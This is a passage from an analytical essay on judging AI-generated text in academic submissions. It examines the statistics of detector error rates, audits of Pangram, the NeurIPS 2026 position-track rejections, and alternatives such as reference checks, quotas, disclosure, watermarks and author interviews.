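because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit at 95% confidence. No flags among 300 human papers still allows a rate of 1%, or 80 false accusations among the conference's 8,000 human papers. Supporting a claim of 0.1% takes 3,000 papers without a flag. With one false positive the limit rises to about $4.7/n$, and with two to about $6.3/n$.

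The rule of three also assumes that the test passages are independent. The research institute Epoch AI tested three commercial detectors on 495 human passages, and Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. For those two, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.6% on the false positive rate. But the passages came from 99 authors, five from each. If errors depend on an author's style, the effective sample size is closer to 99 and the limit closer to 3%. Epoch AI mentions this dependence. An editor can avoid it by testing on one paper per author or research group.

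Large tests are expensive. Pangram 4 costs $0.05 per 100 words, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* (2026). At that price, testing one 8,000-word paper costs $4, and testing 3,000 costs $12,000. Kharisma cites a group at TU Darmstadt that left commercial detectors out of a benchmark because testing them would have cost more than $1,500.

### Choosing the papers

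The best human-written texts for the test are a venue's own submissions from before 2022, including those it rejected. They match new submissions in field, genre, length and mix of authors, and no copy-editor has worked on them. Many rejected manuscripts never appeared in public, so a detector is less likely to have been trained on them than on published papers. If a detector was trained on a paper, its not flagging that paper is little evidence of how it will perform on new ones. Because the manuscripts are confidential, the venue would need a legal basis for sending them to a company, or a detector it can run on its own computers.

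The test papers must also match the submissions in file format. Las Vergnas notes that Pangram 4.1's model card puts reference sections outside the detector's scope, so an editor who plans to strip the references from submissions should strip them from the test papers too. The human-written and machine-written test papers should have the same layout, which a surface probe like Voznyuk and Grabovoy's can check in seconds.

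One person can run a small local test. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don’t Like It*, Reagle ran Pangram on his own archive of coursework. It rated all 278 student responses from before ChatGPT's release as human-written. Testing these and 300 later responses cost about $30. By the rule of three, the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.1%. That may be low enough for deciding which students to talk to, but not for automatic penalties.

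The machine-written test papers need equal care, because a detector may catch less machine text in scholarly papers than in other genres. When Epoch AI gave three current models a short, plain request, Pangram caught every passage. When Epoch AI asked them to imitate a particular author, Pangram missed 1% of the fiction and 25% of the scientific writing. GPTZero missed 2% and 24%, and Originality.ai missed 5% and 29%. Rewording machine text also generally lowers detection rates, so a rate measured on unaltered text is close to the best an editor can expect.

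Test results also go out of date, as Pangram's did when GPT-5.4 came out. In the test by Ren and colleagues, Pangram still flagged none of the human abstracts, so testing it only on human papers would have missed the problem.

Finally, the test should include a simple detector for comparison. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary RoBERTa model on the same peer reviews that the developers of another detector, Anchor, had used to set its threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, RoBERTa caught nearly all of GPT-4o's reviews, while Anchor caught 63.5%. Shen and colleagues criticize the common practice of comparing new detectors only with OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, which makes almost any detector look good. A venue with enough past submissions could train its own baseline but, as with any detector, would have to retest it on new generators.

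### Who is wrongly flagged?

A detector's average error rate can hide the fact that most of its errors occur in one group of writers. The best-known example is *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that learners had written for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as machine-written, but they made few such errors on essays by American schoolchildren. The likely cause was the learners' low perplexity scores, which mean that a language model can easily predict the text. Learners tend to score low because they use common words in common patterns.

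Those detectors are obsolete, and tests of newer ones have not reproduced the result. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 essays, though the true rate could still be as high as 3.3%. The essays had also been public for about three years, and according to the same model card, developers can easily train on a benchmark once it is released.

Pangram has also tested version 4 on 25,996 essays by American students, including English-language learners, and reports no false positives in any subgroup. Bender finds this suspect because perfect results usually point to a fault in the test, such as test texts that were also in the training data. That is a fair worry with a public collection of essays, but the lack of false positives alone is weaker grounds for suspicion. At Pangram's claimed false positive rate of 0.0041%, a test of this size would produce about one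 false positive on average, and none about a third of the time.

Neither set of essays consists of research papers. Kharisma describes the test closest to a journal's situation, a Vrije Universiteit Brussel test of 160 academic papers of at least 4,000 words. Pangram found no AI text in the 40 that graduate students had written in English as a second language. With only 40 papers, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 7.5%.

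Masrour and colleagues give a false positive rate of 0.02% for academic writing in English and 0.17% for academic writing put through Google Translate. The second figure represents a single error in 600 texts, which is too few to show that translation raises the rate. Pangram 4.1's card puts AI translations out of scope, so the detector is not meant to judge a paper that its author drafted in Chinese and had a model translate.

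The old bias against second-language writers may well be gone from the best commercial detectors, but there is little evidence on second-language researchers. A venue can gather its own by reporting false positives separately for them. The rule of three then applies to each group, so ruling out a false-positive rate above 1% among second-language authors takes about 300 of their human-written papers with none flagged. The venue should also report error rates by author as well as by paper, because someone who submits five papers has five chances of a false flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports error rates for both applicants and essays.

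Unequal checking can harm a group even when the detector has the same false positive rate for everyone. Bender argues that people use such software to make racism look objective. She wrote her essay after a critic accused the winner of the 2026 Caine Prize for African writing of using a language model. If editors scan only the papers they already suspect, and suspect one group five times as often, that group will receive five times as many false flags per author. Scanning every submission, or a random sample, removes this source of unfairness.

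Complaints from authors can't be used to estimate the missing rates, because nobody can count the cases that go unreported or verify the ones that are reported. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose prospective client said several detectors had flagged her sample. She says she wrote it all herself and let the matter drop. Her account shows how a false flag can harm a writer.

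### Audits of commercial detectors

Pangram 4 has the lowest published error rate. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026) gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, or about one human text in 24,000, a miss rate of 0.3396% and an AUROC of 0.9916. Pangram ran these tests on its own product. Kharisma, who works for a firm that sells an AI writing tool and checks its drafts with Pangram, reports, citing the model card, that the false positive rate was measured on a million English web texts. The evaluation excludes mathematical prompts, and version 4 later missed about two-thirds of the machine-written text when tested on proofs.

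The three figures cannot all describe one score on one set of texts. A detector that catches 99.66% of machine texts and flags 0.0041% of human ones must score the machine text higher in at least 99.66% of machine-human pairs (0.9966 × 0.99996), so its AUROC could not be as low as 0.9916. The AUROC presumably comes from a harder collection or a different output of the model, so an editor should not assume that the very low error rates hold for the texts Pangram used to measure it.

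Jabarian and Imas, two economists at the University of Chicago, ran the most widely cited outside test, with funding from their university and Google's cloud research programme. They declare no conflict of interest. They compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and a RoBERTa detector on 1,992 human passages and matching texts by four models. Only Pangram kept false positives at or below 0.5% without losing accuracy. But none of the human passages were scholarly. Half were excerpts from old novels, and the rest were news, blogs, reviews and résumés. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), contrasts commercial detectors with "open source options" that misclassify up to 78% of human text. The RoBERTa detector was the only open one tested, and it was trained on the output of GPT-2, so the result can't be generalised to all open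 detectors.

Kharisma gives Pangram's false positive rate in that study as 0.1% and uses the rule of three to calculate an upper limit of 0.15%. But the rule of three assumes no errors, and a rate of 0.1% in 1,992 passages means about two. The upper limit for two errors is 0.32%.

When Kharisma wrote in August 2026, nobody outside the company had published a test of version 4. Two followed in October. *SnapJudge* tested it on mathematical papers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used it to check another detector, and it flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from the study's control period. These are the results on human text, with the highest true rate that each would allow at 95% confidence if the texts were independent:

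| Test | Pangram version | Human texts | Flagged | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glickenhaus and colleagues | 4 | 1,000,000 web texts | About 41 | 0.005% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 4 | 20,100 web pages | 2 | 0.03% |
| Jabarian and Imas | Mid-2025 | 1,992 everyday passages | About 2 | 0.32% |
| Epoch AI, all genres | 3.3.2 | 495 passages | 0 | 0.6% |
| Epoch AI, science only | 3.3.2 | 165 arXiv passages | 0 | 1.8% |

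The outside results are all consistent with Pangram's figure, but only the web-page test comes close to confirming it. A detector would have to check about 73,000 human texts without flagging any to show that its false-positive rate is no higher than 0.0041%.

For scholarly writing, the largest tests are again the company's own. Masrour and colleagues report that version 3.3 flagged 0.01% of 65,053 biomedical papers, against 0.49% of 12,769 poems. Other makers' figures are harder to compare because each uses its own texts. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* cites a Turnitin white paper that gives a false positive rate of 0.51% for academic writing. At that rate, about 41 of the conference's 8,000 human papers would be wrongly flagged. In Epoch AI's test, Originality.ai flagged 16 of 165 passages of human fiction but only one of 165 scientific passages, so a single average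 would understate its error rate for fiction and overstate it for science.

Jabarian and Imas expect their results to become outdated quickly and call for routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks. An audit for scholarly publishing would need a shared pool of unpublished, pre-2022 submissions from many fields that detector makers cannot train on.

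## What happened when NeurIPS rejected papers on a detector's score?

On 2 June 2026 the chairs of the NeurIPS position paper track announced that they were rejecting 178 of its 969 submissions without review, mainly because of their scores from the detector Pangram. For another 123, the chairs required evidence of substantial human work and said that papers without it could also be rejected. The two groups together made up 31% of submissions to the track. The chairs' post on the NeurIPS blog gives their thresholds, tests and reasons in enough detail for outsiders to check how well the evidence supports the decisions.

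### The rule

The NeurIPS call for position papers restricted AI use in the final text to copy-editing and similar peripheral changes. When submitting, authors had to state how they had used AI tools and attest that they had followed this rule. Under the call, a breach could lead to desk rejection of any work they had submitted to the track. The call contained no mention of a detector and no request that authors keep their drafts.

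The chairs justify the rule mainly by its effect on reviewers. They describe AI-generated text as often polished but liable to differ from what its authors meant, so reviewers end up doing the checking that the authors skipped. Reviewers' time was already short. In March, NeurIPS (2026) reported that about 35% of the track's reviewers had been unresponsive the year before, which delayed decisions and forced the chairs to find emergency replacements.

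### Scores before and after the windows shrank

The chairs first ran Pangram 3.3.2 with its default windows of 250 to 350 words and took the percentage of windows above the 0.75 cut-off as each paper's score. In 273 submissions, or 28.2%, Pangram flagged every window. The chairs found this surprisingly high and scored papers from other venues for comparison:

| Papers | Score of 50% or more | 90% or more | 100% | Papers tested |
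|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% | 8.2% | 536 |
| Position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% | 28.2% | 971 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% | 2.1% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 159 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 204 |

FAccT is a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and many of its papers resemble position papers in style and content. The 2022 papers predate ChatGPT, so they serve as a control. The 2025 papers are a less useful comparison because they were all accepted, whereas the NeurIPS rows cover submissions.

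The chairs attribute the high scores partly to something specific to their track and partly to a general rise in AI use. The rise within the track may be smaller than it looks, because the table covers only 536 of the 657 submissions that *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track* (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025) reports for that year. If the chairs desk-rejected the missing papers, and those papers had more machine text than the rest, the 2025 percentages are too low.

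Long windows can exaggerate how much of a paper a model wrote. Suppose a model wrote 200 words of a 300-word window and the author wrote the other 100. If Pangram flags the window, all 300 words count towards the score. With 100-word windows, the same passage might produce two flagged windows and one unflagged. deBoer (2026) reports such an effect. Pangram labelled a section of his essay, about 300 words long, as AI-written, but when he broke that section up, it labelled the pieces human-written.

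The chairs therefore tried windows of about 100 and about 50 words. Shorter windows also give the detector less evidence, so they measured the loss on ten position papers that ChatGPT had generated:

| Window length | Average score | Papers scoring 50% or more | 70% or more | 90% or more | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| About 100 words | 91% | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
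| About 50 words | 61.8% | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

They chose 100 words, which made a 90% cut-off strict, since three of the ten generated papers scored below it. With only ten papers tested, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The share of submissions scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%, a drop of about 70%. Results on the generated papers suggest that lost sensitivity explains some of this drop, but probably not all of it. The other papers that fell below 90% may have mixed human and machine text within the longer windows, as the chairs had suspected, or their authors may have edited the machine text enough to make short stretches hard to recognise. The share of submissions with at least half of their windows flagged fell less, from 70.5% to 62.3%.

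### What 159 papers and ten passages can establish

Pangram flagged fewer than half of the windows in each of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022. By the rule of three, its false positive rate at that threshold could still be as high as 3/159, or about 1.9%. If people had written all 969 submissions unaided, Pangram would flag at least half of the windows in about 18 of them at a rate of 1.9%, and in about one at 0.1%, the upper figure the chairs take from internal and external audits.

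Eighteen false positives is the upper limit, and the control result is equally consistent with a rate of zero. That limit is low enough to show that the track had a problem. With the same default windows, about 683 submissions scored 50% or more, and false positives at the highest rate the control allows would explain fewer than 3% of them. The calculation is much less useful to an author among the 178, because it can't identify which papers would be false positives.

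The ceiling also applies only to papers like the ones tested. The FAccT papers had passed peer review and had been public for about four years, so Pangram's developers may have trained on some of them. The chairs scored these papers with the default windows but based their decisions on 100-word windows. The change may not matter much, because the detector would have to make a great many errors on a human-written paper to score it at 80% or 90% with either window length, but the post gives no 100-word scores for the control papers. The outside audit published by the Becker Friedman Institute found error rates near zero, but none of its test texts were scholarly.

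A false positive rate for unaided writing doesn't measure how often Pangram flags authors who used AI as the rule allowed. To find out how Pangram treats permitted editing, the chairs took a random 100-word passage from each of ten 2022 FAccT papers and had GPT-5.5 process it in different ways, from proofreading to writing a new passage. (The post mentions 12 kinds of AI use and two additional experiments, but its table lists ten kinds and the two experiments.) For one kind, which they call hybrid revision, a model and a person took turns, each editing the passage twice.

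The chairs report that Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible passages and none of the passages from permissible uses. In another experiment, they cut off the end of each passage and had the model complete it. Pangram never flagged a passage in which the model had supplied 20% or less of the text, so an author who let a model finish an occasional sentence would probably not have been flagged.

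With only ten passages tested and none flagged, the true flagging rate for a given kind of editing could still be as high as 26%. At the 3.1% rate that Saha and colleagues measured for AI-polished peer reviews, a test of ten passages would produce no flags 73% of the time. The chairs acknowledge the small sample but conclude that papers with very high scores did not comply.

Their conclusion is stronger for a whole paper than for a passage, because an occasional flagged window won't push a paper over a cut-off of 80% or 90%. The authors at risk are those whose permitted editing resembles machine text throughout the paper. A test that takes one passage from each paper can't show how many such authors there are. A better test would have used whole papers, copy-edited by several models with the authors' consent and scored with 100-word windows. The chairs could have run it before the submission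 deadline.

### The decisions

The chairs combined the scores with information about the authors:

| Outcome | Score | Further condition | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection without appeal | 90% or more | None | 77 |
| Rejection without appeal | 80% or more | An author submitted several solo papers, at least one of them scoring this high, or an author had another desk rejection | 79 |
| Rejection without appeal | 50% or more | The author declared no AI use or made no declaration | 22 |
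| Request for evidence | 80% to just under 90% | None | 123 |

Some of the post's numbers are inconsistent. The number of submissions is 969 in one place and 971 in another, which is a minor difference. The larger discrepancy is in the number of papers scoring 90% or more with 100-word windows. In one place it is 12.7% of submissions, or 123 papers, but the decision table lists 77 papers in that range and 123 between 80% and 90%.

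The figures could all be correct if the chairs counted 46 of the highest-scoring papers in the rows with a further condition, though the two groups of 123 would then be a coincidence. Otherwise, one of the figures is wrong. As the table stands, 101 of the 178 rejections depended on something besides the score. If 123 papers reached 90%, the number would be only 55.

Pangram flagged at least half of the shorter windows in about 604 submissions, and the chairs acted against 301 of them. The thresholds let the other 300 or so, nearly a third of the track, go on to review. If the chairs applied their table consistently, all of these papers came with a declaration of some AI use.

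### Scores and declarations that support each other

The chairs' table sets the lowest rejection threshold for authors who declare no AI use. If an author writes a paper unaided, truthfully declares no AI use, and receives a mistaken score of 55%, the paper is rejected without appeal. The same paper would have gone to review if the author had falsely claimed to have used AI for copy-editing.

The reasoning behind this row is circular. A declaration of no AI use counts against an author only if it is false, and the only evidence that it is false is the score. Honest and dishonest authors would both make this declaration, so it doesn't help tell them apart. If the score is right, the declaration does make the offence worse, because the author has broken the rule and lied about it.

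The damage from the circularity depends on how often Pangram gives a human-written paper a score above 50%. Suppose researchers wrote 300 submissions without AI and said so. At the 1.9% ceiling, about six of these submissions would have crossed the threshold, or about a quarter of the 22 papers in this row. At 0.1%, the expected number is 0.3. The chairs argue that they used conservative thresholds and every available measure to separate responsible from irresponsible use. The FAccT control supports them, since none of its papers reached 50%, but 159 control papers are too few to establish a low enough ceiling when only 22 papers in this row were rejected.

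The condition about an author's other papers has a similar weakness. A detector tends to repeat its errors on papers by the same author, so two errors could be mistaken for independent evidence against both papers. A co-author's rejected paper could also count against people who had no part in writing it.

### Rejection without appeal

The chairs rejected papers without appeal, as is normal for desk rejections, only when they considered the evidence sufficient. Conferences also desk-reject papers for exceeding the page limit or revealing the authors' names, but anyone can confirm those faults by opening the file. These rejections rested on an inference from the paper's wording, which authors had no way to contest.

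The track had been more cautious in 2025. Engelhardt and Gorman report that the chairs checked each desk rejection in two passes, let a few papers through after debate and considered a public appeals process. Many of the papers rejected that year promoted a technical method instead of arguing a position, according to the track's NeurIPS announcement for 2026, so a second reader could judge them independently. The 2026 post doesn't mention anyone reading the papers before rejecting them. Reading 178 nine-page papers would have been a large job, but a smaller one than reviewing them.

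The chairs also lost the best available test of their method when they refused appeals. If they had let all 178 authors respond, and a handful had produced convincing drafts, the chairs would have learned something about Pangram's errors on the kind of text at issue, which is evidence that no control sample from another conference can replace.

### Who has to prove what

The 123 authors whom the chairs asked for evidence had until 15 June, 13 days after the announcement. Each had to supply an online version of the paper with a version history and identify three points in it: one before the use of AI, when the substance was already complete; one straight after the heaviest AI edits; and the submitted paper. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substantive content and that people had verified the result through later edits. The chairs said they might consider "well-motivated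 equivalents".

A practical reason for placing the burden on authors is that only they know how they wrote the paper, and a conference that had to prove each case would need far more time than its volunteers have. The chairs say that responsible and irresponsible heavy users of AI often look the same from the outside, and that the research community should not have to do the work of telling them apart. Authors can avoid the trouble by using less AI in their final drafts or by keeping records.

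That advice came too late for the authors who received it. The call had required a declaration and an attestation, and an author could comply fully with both while writing in a program that keeps no history. The demand for proof is also easier to meet for people who used AI than for people who did not. Someone given a high score by mistake cannot show where AI use began, because there was none, and must hope that the chairs accept other evidence. Since the call had not specified which records to keep, missing records are very weak evidence of a breach, yet the chairs announced that they would reject any paper without proof. This objection would be much weaker if a future call specified the records in advance, and the chairs expect such records to become standard.

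Pangram's score responds to a paper's wording, but on appeal the version history has to show where the content came from. An author who let a model reword the whole paper could therefore pass the appeal if the claims and reasoning stayed the same. That is a sensible reading of the rule, since the chairs call its borderline ambiguous and classed heavy line editing as borderline permissible. But some authors rejected without appeal might have passed the test the chairs set for the others.

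The results of the appeals do not appear to be public. Later in June, NeurIPS (2026) repeated the figures of 178 and 123 in its newsletter and described the decision as difficult, but did not report any outcomes. The track's final decisions were due on 24 September. Without knowing how many of the 123 appealed and how many succeeded, nobody can say how often a paper scoring between 80% and 90% had really broken the rules. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because authors could withdraw instead of appealing, and they might have done so because they had broken the rules or because they lacked the records or time to appeal.

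### Is machine wording the right thing to forbid?

The chairs accept that someone could use AI responsibly, by checking every line and having the model only rephrase the author's own ideas, but they argue that a reader can't tell when this has happened. If the text is recognisably machine-written, reviewers have to trust the author's word, and so many submissions seemed to break the rule that the chairs concluded reviewers could not. They add that, in argumentative work, AI writing brings the community too little benefit to outweigh this problem.

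The argument doesn't depend on machine-written papers being bad, so it is harder to answer than a complaint about quality. Las Vergnas objects that identical wording can come from careful or careless thinking, which is close to the chairs' premise. The chairs conclude that authors should supply wording that lets reviewers tell careful thinking from careless thinking.

However, a person can rewrite a model's argument in their own words without understanding it, and the detector would give the paper a low score. The rule also burdens some authors more than others. An author who writes a draft in Korean and has a model translate it has done all the intellectual work, but the chairs classed translation as only borderline permissible. The chairs do not report how many flagged papers came from authors who write English as a second language.

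A rule on wording is therefore easiest to justify when most of a paper's contribution is in its wording, as in a position paper, and when the rule is clear enough for authors to follow. The track met the first condition better than the second, because its phrase "similar peripheral changes" leaves it unclear whether a lot of ordinary editing is allowed.

### The same scores at a workshop

In August 2026 the chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers how neural networks work internally, reported the results of scoring their own submissions with the same version of Pangram and the same 0.75 cut-off for each window. Submissions to the workshop had grown from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026.

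The results give some support to the idea that papers with machine wording tend to be weaker. More than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had under a quarter of their windows flagged. Rejected papers had the most machine text, and heavily flagged papers had a much lower acceptance rate. Reviewers may have marked some papers down because they disliked the style, so the pattern does not prove that the research was worse.

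Solo papers rose from about 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and papers by people who were first author on more than one submission rose from 6% to 19%. Both groups of papers had more flagged text than average, so the NeurIPS chairs had some reason to look harder at authors with several solo papers. But a group's tendency is weak evidence about any one author, and a researcher who has no colleagues to write with will submit alone.

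By 2026, Pangram flagged every window in 17% of the workshop's reviews. For 24 heavily machine-written papers that had received at least one machine-written and one human review, the machine-written reviews gave recommendation scores 1.38 points higher on average. The sample is small, and reviewers who rely on a model may be more generous to all papers. But if the pattern holds elsewhere, relying on peer review to filter out machine-written papers would favour the submissions that the NeurIPS chairs most wanted to keep out.

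The workshop's chairs nevertheless used the detector only to decide which papers to read. They scored the abstracts with Pangram and checked every bibliography for invented references, and a chair then read each flagged paper. They desk-rejected 59 of the 801 submissions, about 7%, and only for an incomprehensible abstract or egregious fabricated citations. A clear, honest paper with a high score could still be reviewed. Some low-effort machine-written papers also got through, and reviewers often complained about having to spend time on them.

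## What can journals and conferences do besides judging the prose?

The workshop's chairs could reject a paper for fabricated citations without knowing who had written it. Checking whether a cited article exists works the same way in philosophy and physics, so it avoids the difficulty detectors have with unfamiliar fields. Several other measures also don't depend on style, but most of them don't show who wrote the text.

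### Invented references and arXiv's ban

arXiv bases its harshest penalty on evidence of this kind. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include invented references and leftover remarks by the model, such as a note telling the author to fill in a table with real numbers.

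arXiv's rule punishes carelessness, which an invented reference proves. Because arXiv lets authors use AI, it doesn't have to show how much of the paper a model wrote. Finding the evidence is harder. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses a detection algorithm to pick out suspect papers and accepts complaints from readers about papers the algorithm misses. Integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

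Most machine-assisted papers would pass a check for invented references. *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, cites a Columbia University study of biomedical papers in PubMed Central. The share with at least one invented reference rose from about 0.04% in 2023 to about 0.57% in early 2026. Even the later figure is far below the share of PubMed abstracts that a model had processed in 2024, which Kobak and colleagues estimated at 13.5% or more.

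Checking for invented references will probably catch even less as tools improve. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from research tools that retrieve real papers and found that they almost never invent one. They do sometimes cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, and somebody has to read the cited paper to catch that.

### Limits on submissions

arXiv also restricts who can submit and how often. First-time contributors need an endorsement from an established author, as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes. The cap of two submissions a month counts rejected papers because moderators have spent time on them too, 闻乐 (2026) explains. One of arXiv's targets is the "salami paper", a slice of a study that its authors could have published whole.

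A cap on how many papers each author can submit is easy to enforce and works the same way in every field, but it provides no evidence about any particular paper. A limit of two a month, for example, would delay a careful researcher with three finished papers but still let a careless one submit two bad papers every month.

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal run by volunteers, introduced an annual submission quota in July 2026, after its submissions had tripled in a year and single-author submissions had grown thirteenfold. Someone who always writes alone may submit two papers a year, while someone who always writes in groups of nine may submit nine. Splitting each paper equally among its authors' quotas would have allowed the second person 18, but TMLR wanted to deter people from adding nominal co-authors to stretch their quotas. Active reviewers get twice the allowance.

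### Disclosure

Many journals ask authors to state how they used AI, as the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises publishers, recommended in 2023. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required disclosure, 27 banned AI, 2 allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no identifiable policy. By October, nearly 800 more required disclosure.

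Hardly any authors disclose their use of AI. He and Bu searched the methods and acknowledgements of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 disclosures, or about 0.1%. The rate had reached 0.43% by early 2025, but their estimate of the proportion of AI content was about 40 times as high. Not all of that difference is rule-breaking, because the search would have missed disclosures in cover letters, which a few journals ask for. The estimate also can't separate substantial AI writing from light editing, which some journals exempt from disclosure.

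It is also unclear whether the rules have any effect. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is close to the share of all the journals that had one, about 70%. AI content grew at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy, so they couldn't compare each journal before and after. They acknowledge that some policies may have been too new to affect the papers they studied, so their evidence doesn't fully support their title.

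Authors have reasons not to disclose AI use. The owner of a firm that edits researchers' papers writes in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren’t Disclosing AI Use* (2026) that many researchers regard AI writing as something like plagiarism, and that more and more clients ask the firm to remove signs of it. A critic quoted in The Scientist's *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* calls nondisclosure a lie and wants publishers to drop vague exemptions such as the one for "light editing".

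Journals also rarely seem to punish undisclosed AI use. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They're Bad*, describes three papers that reputable journals sent him to review within two months. He judged all three to be largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required disclosure, and none of the authors had fully complied. The editors declined to act, and some told him that their publisher had ruled out formal enforcement. Munger had only his own impression of the prose to go on, which illustrates the weakness of a disclosure rule, because an editor can't show that a statement is false without a confession or some other evidence.

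### Records of writing and watermarks

A version history, which the NeurIPS chairs demanded from 123 authors, can show that the claims and reasoning existed before a model reworded them. It works in any discipline, but only for authors who kept one. An author can also fake one by retyping a model's paper over several weeks and making a few corrections. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) point out in *greCAPTCHA* that provenance records take time for authors to maintain and for evaluators to inspect.

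A watermark is a pattern that a generator's developer builds into its choice of words. In one common design, a secret key and the preceding token determine a random split of the vocabulary into two halves, "green" and "red", and the model favours green tokens. A person who doesn't know the key will choose green about half the time. If $G$ of a text's $T$ tokens are green, the evidence for a watermark is

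$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

If 260 of a passage's 400 tokens are green, $z$ is 6. Assuming the tokens are independent, a human text would score that high about once in a billion times. That figure comes from the random split rather than a sample of human writing, so an editor wouldn't need to recalibrate the test for economics or history.

The detection rate for watermarks would still vary by field. A formula or a stock phrase leaves a model few acceptable tokens, so a proof would carry a weaker watermark than an essay of the same length. Watermarking also needs every developer to cooperate, and people who run an open model on their own computers can leave the watermark out. *Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that paraphrasing can remove signals carried by individual tokens. Polishing and generation both leave a model's choice of words on the page, so a watermark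 does not help a venue that allows one and forbids the other.

### Asking the authors

Las Vergnas imagines two researchers who submit identical text. An editor could probably tell which of them had thought the argument through by asking each to explain it.

Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of TMLR, tried this between 14 and 28 August 2026. He informally picked ten papers that were heading for desk rejection and invited their authors to a conversation. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one missed the appointment, which left seven papers. Most of the ten had a single author. Shah asked basic questions about the problem, the notation and the claimed results, then more detailed ones about technical expressions, theory and experimental design. 机器之心 gives the results:

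| Answers | Papers |
|---|---|
| Answered everything | 1 |
| Explained the general idea but struggled with technical details | 3 |
| Could not answer basic questions | 3 |

The last three papers each had a single author. Two of these authors seemed to understand almost none of the content, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported several key results claimed in its abstract. TMLR's summary, that most authors could not answer "basic or technical questions", combines the last two rows.

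The author who answered everything understood the paper but had still made a serious error in one of its main conclusions, and admitted it. TMLR rejected that paper but invited a corrected version. It rejected the other nine without allowing resubmission.

Shah had no comparison group. He didn't interview authors whose papers had passed the first screening, and there are no such interviews from before ChatGPT. Some students may always have struggled to explain theory that a supervisor or collaborator supplied. The sample was also small and consisted entirely of papers that editors already considered weak. The trial shows that some authors submit papers they can't explain, but not how many do or whether AI is the cause.

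Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on the interviews for eight papers, or about three hours per paper. Asking the questions in writing would be quicker but much less informative. After their interviews, two authors who had failed the basic questions emailed him answers, and Pangram rated both emails 100% AI.

Payan, Shah and colleagues have automated the interview. Their system, greCAPTCHA, uses a language model to write questions from a paper and its author's statement of contribution. The questions might cover why the researchers chose a method, or under what conditions the main finding would fail. In a supervised test, 31 researchers answered eight questions about a paper of their own and eight about a paper they had received the day before, with 15 minutes for each set. Their scores distinguished their own papers from the others with an AUROC of 0.90. The multiple-choice questions were nearly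 useless, with an AUROC of 0.595, because participants could search the PDF for the answers. Without these questions, the overall AUROC rose to 0.934.

One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper from beginning to end but scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. Scores on unfamiliar papers did not differ detectably between papers inside and outside a participant's field, but with about 15 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for experts. Most participants worked in computing or cognitive science, so it is unknown how well the questions and grading would work in history or chemistry.

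The errors are a more serious problem. 机器之心 puts the lowest error rate at about 20%, and takes this to mean that one genuine author in five could fail. Some participants objected to rigid grading, including one whom the system had marked wrong about something they had designed themselves. Others worried that the test would penalise slow typists, disabled researchers and people who write English as a second language. Payan and colleagues say that a poor answer should not by itself prove a breach of policy.

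The journal TMLR plans to require some authors to take an automated interview before their papers can go to full review, starting in January 2027 (*Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research*, 2026). An author who had a model write the whole paper could still pass by studying it. TMLR might accept this, because it wants authors who can take responsibility for the work.

### Should editors ignore who wrote the paper?

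Munger argues that editors already have the power they need, because they can desk-reject a paper for prose that falls below academic standards without mentioning AI. He offers this as a middle ground for people who don't want to build a commercial detector into journals' procedures, though he also finds it plausible to run every article through Pangram. He is editing a journal issue on the assumption that authors use AI at every stage, with the requirement that the result be good. A referee quoted in Daily Nous' *If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026) similarly says that the suspicious papers they have seen were bad enough to reject on substance, and that a paper that gives its readers understanding would be worth publishing whoever wrote it.

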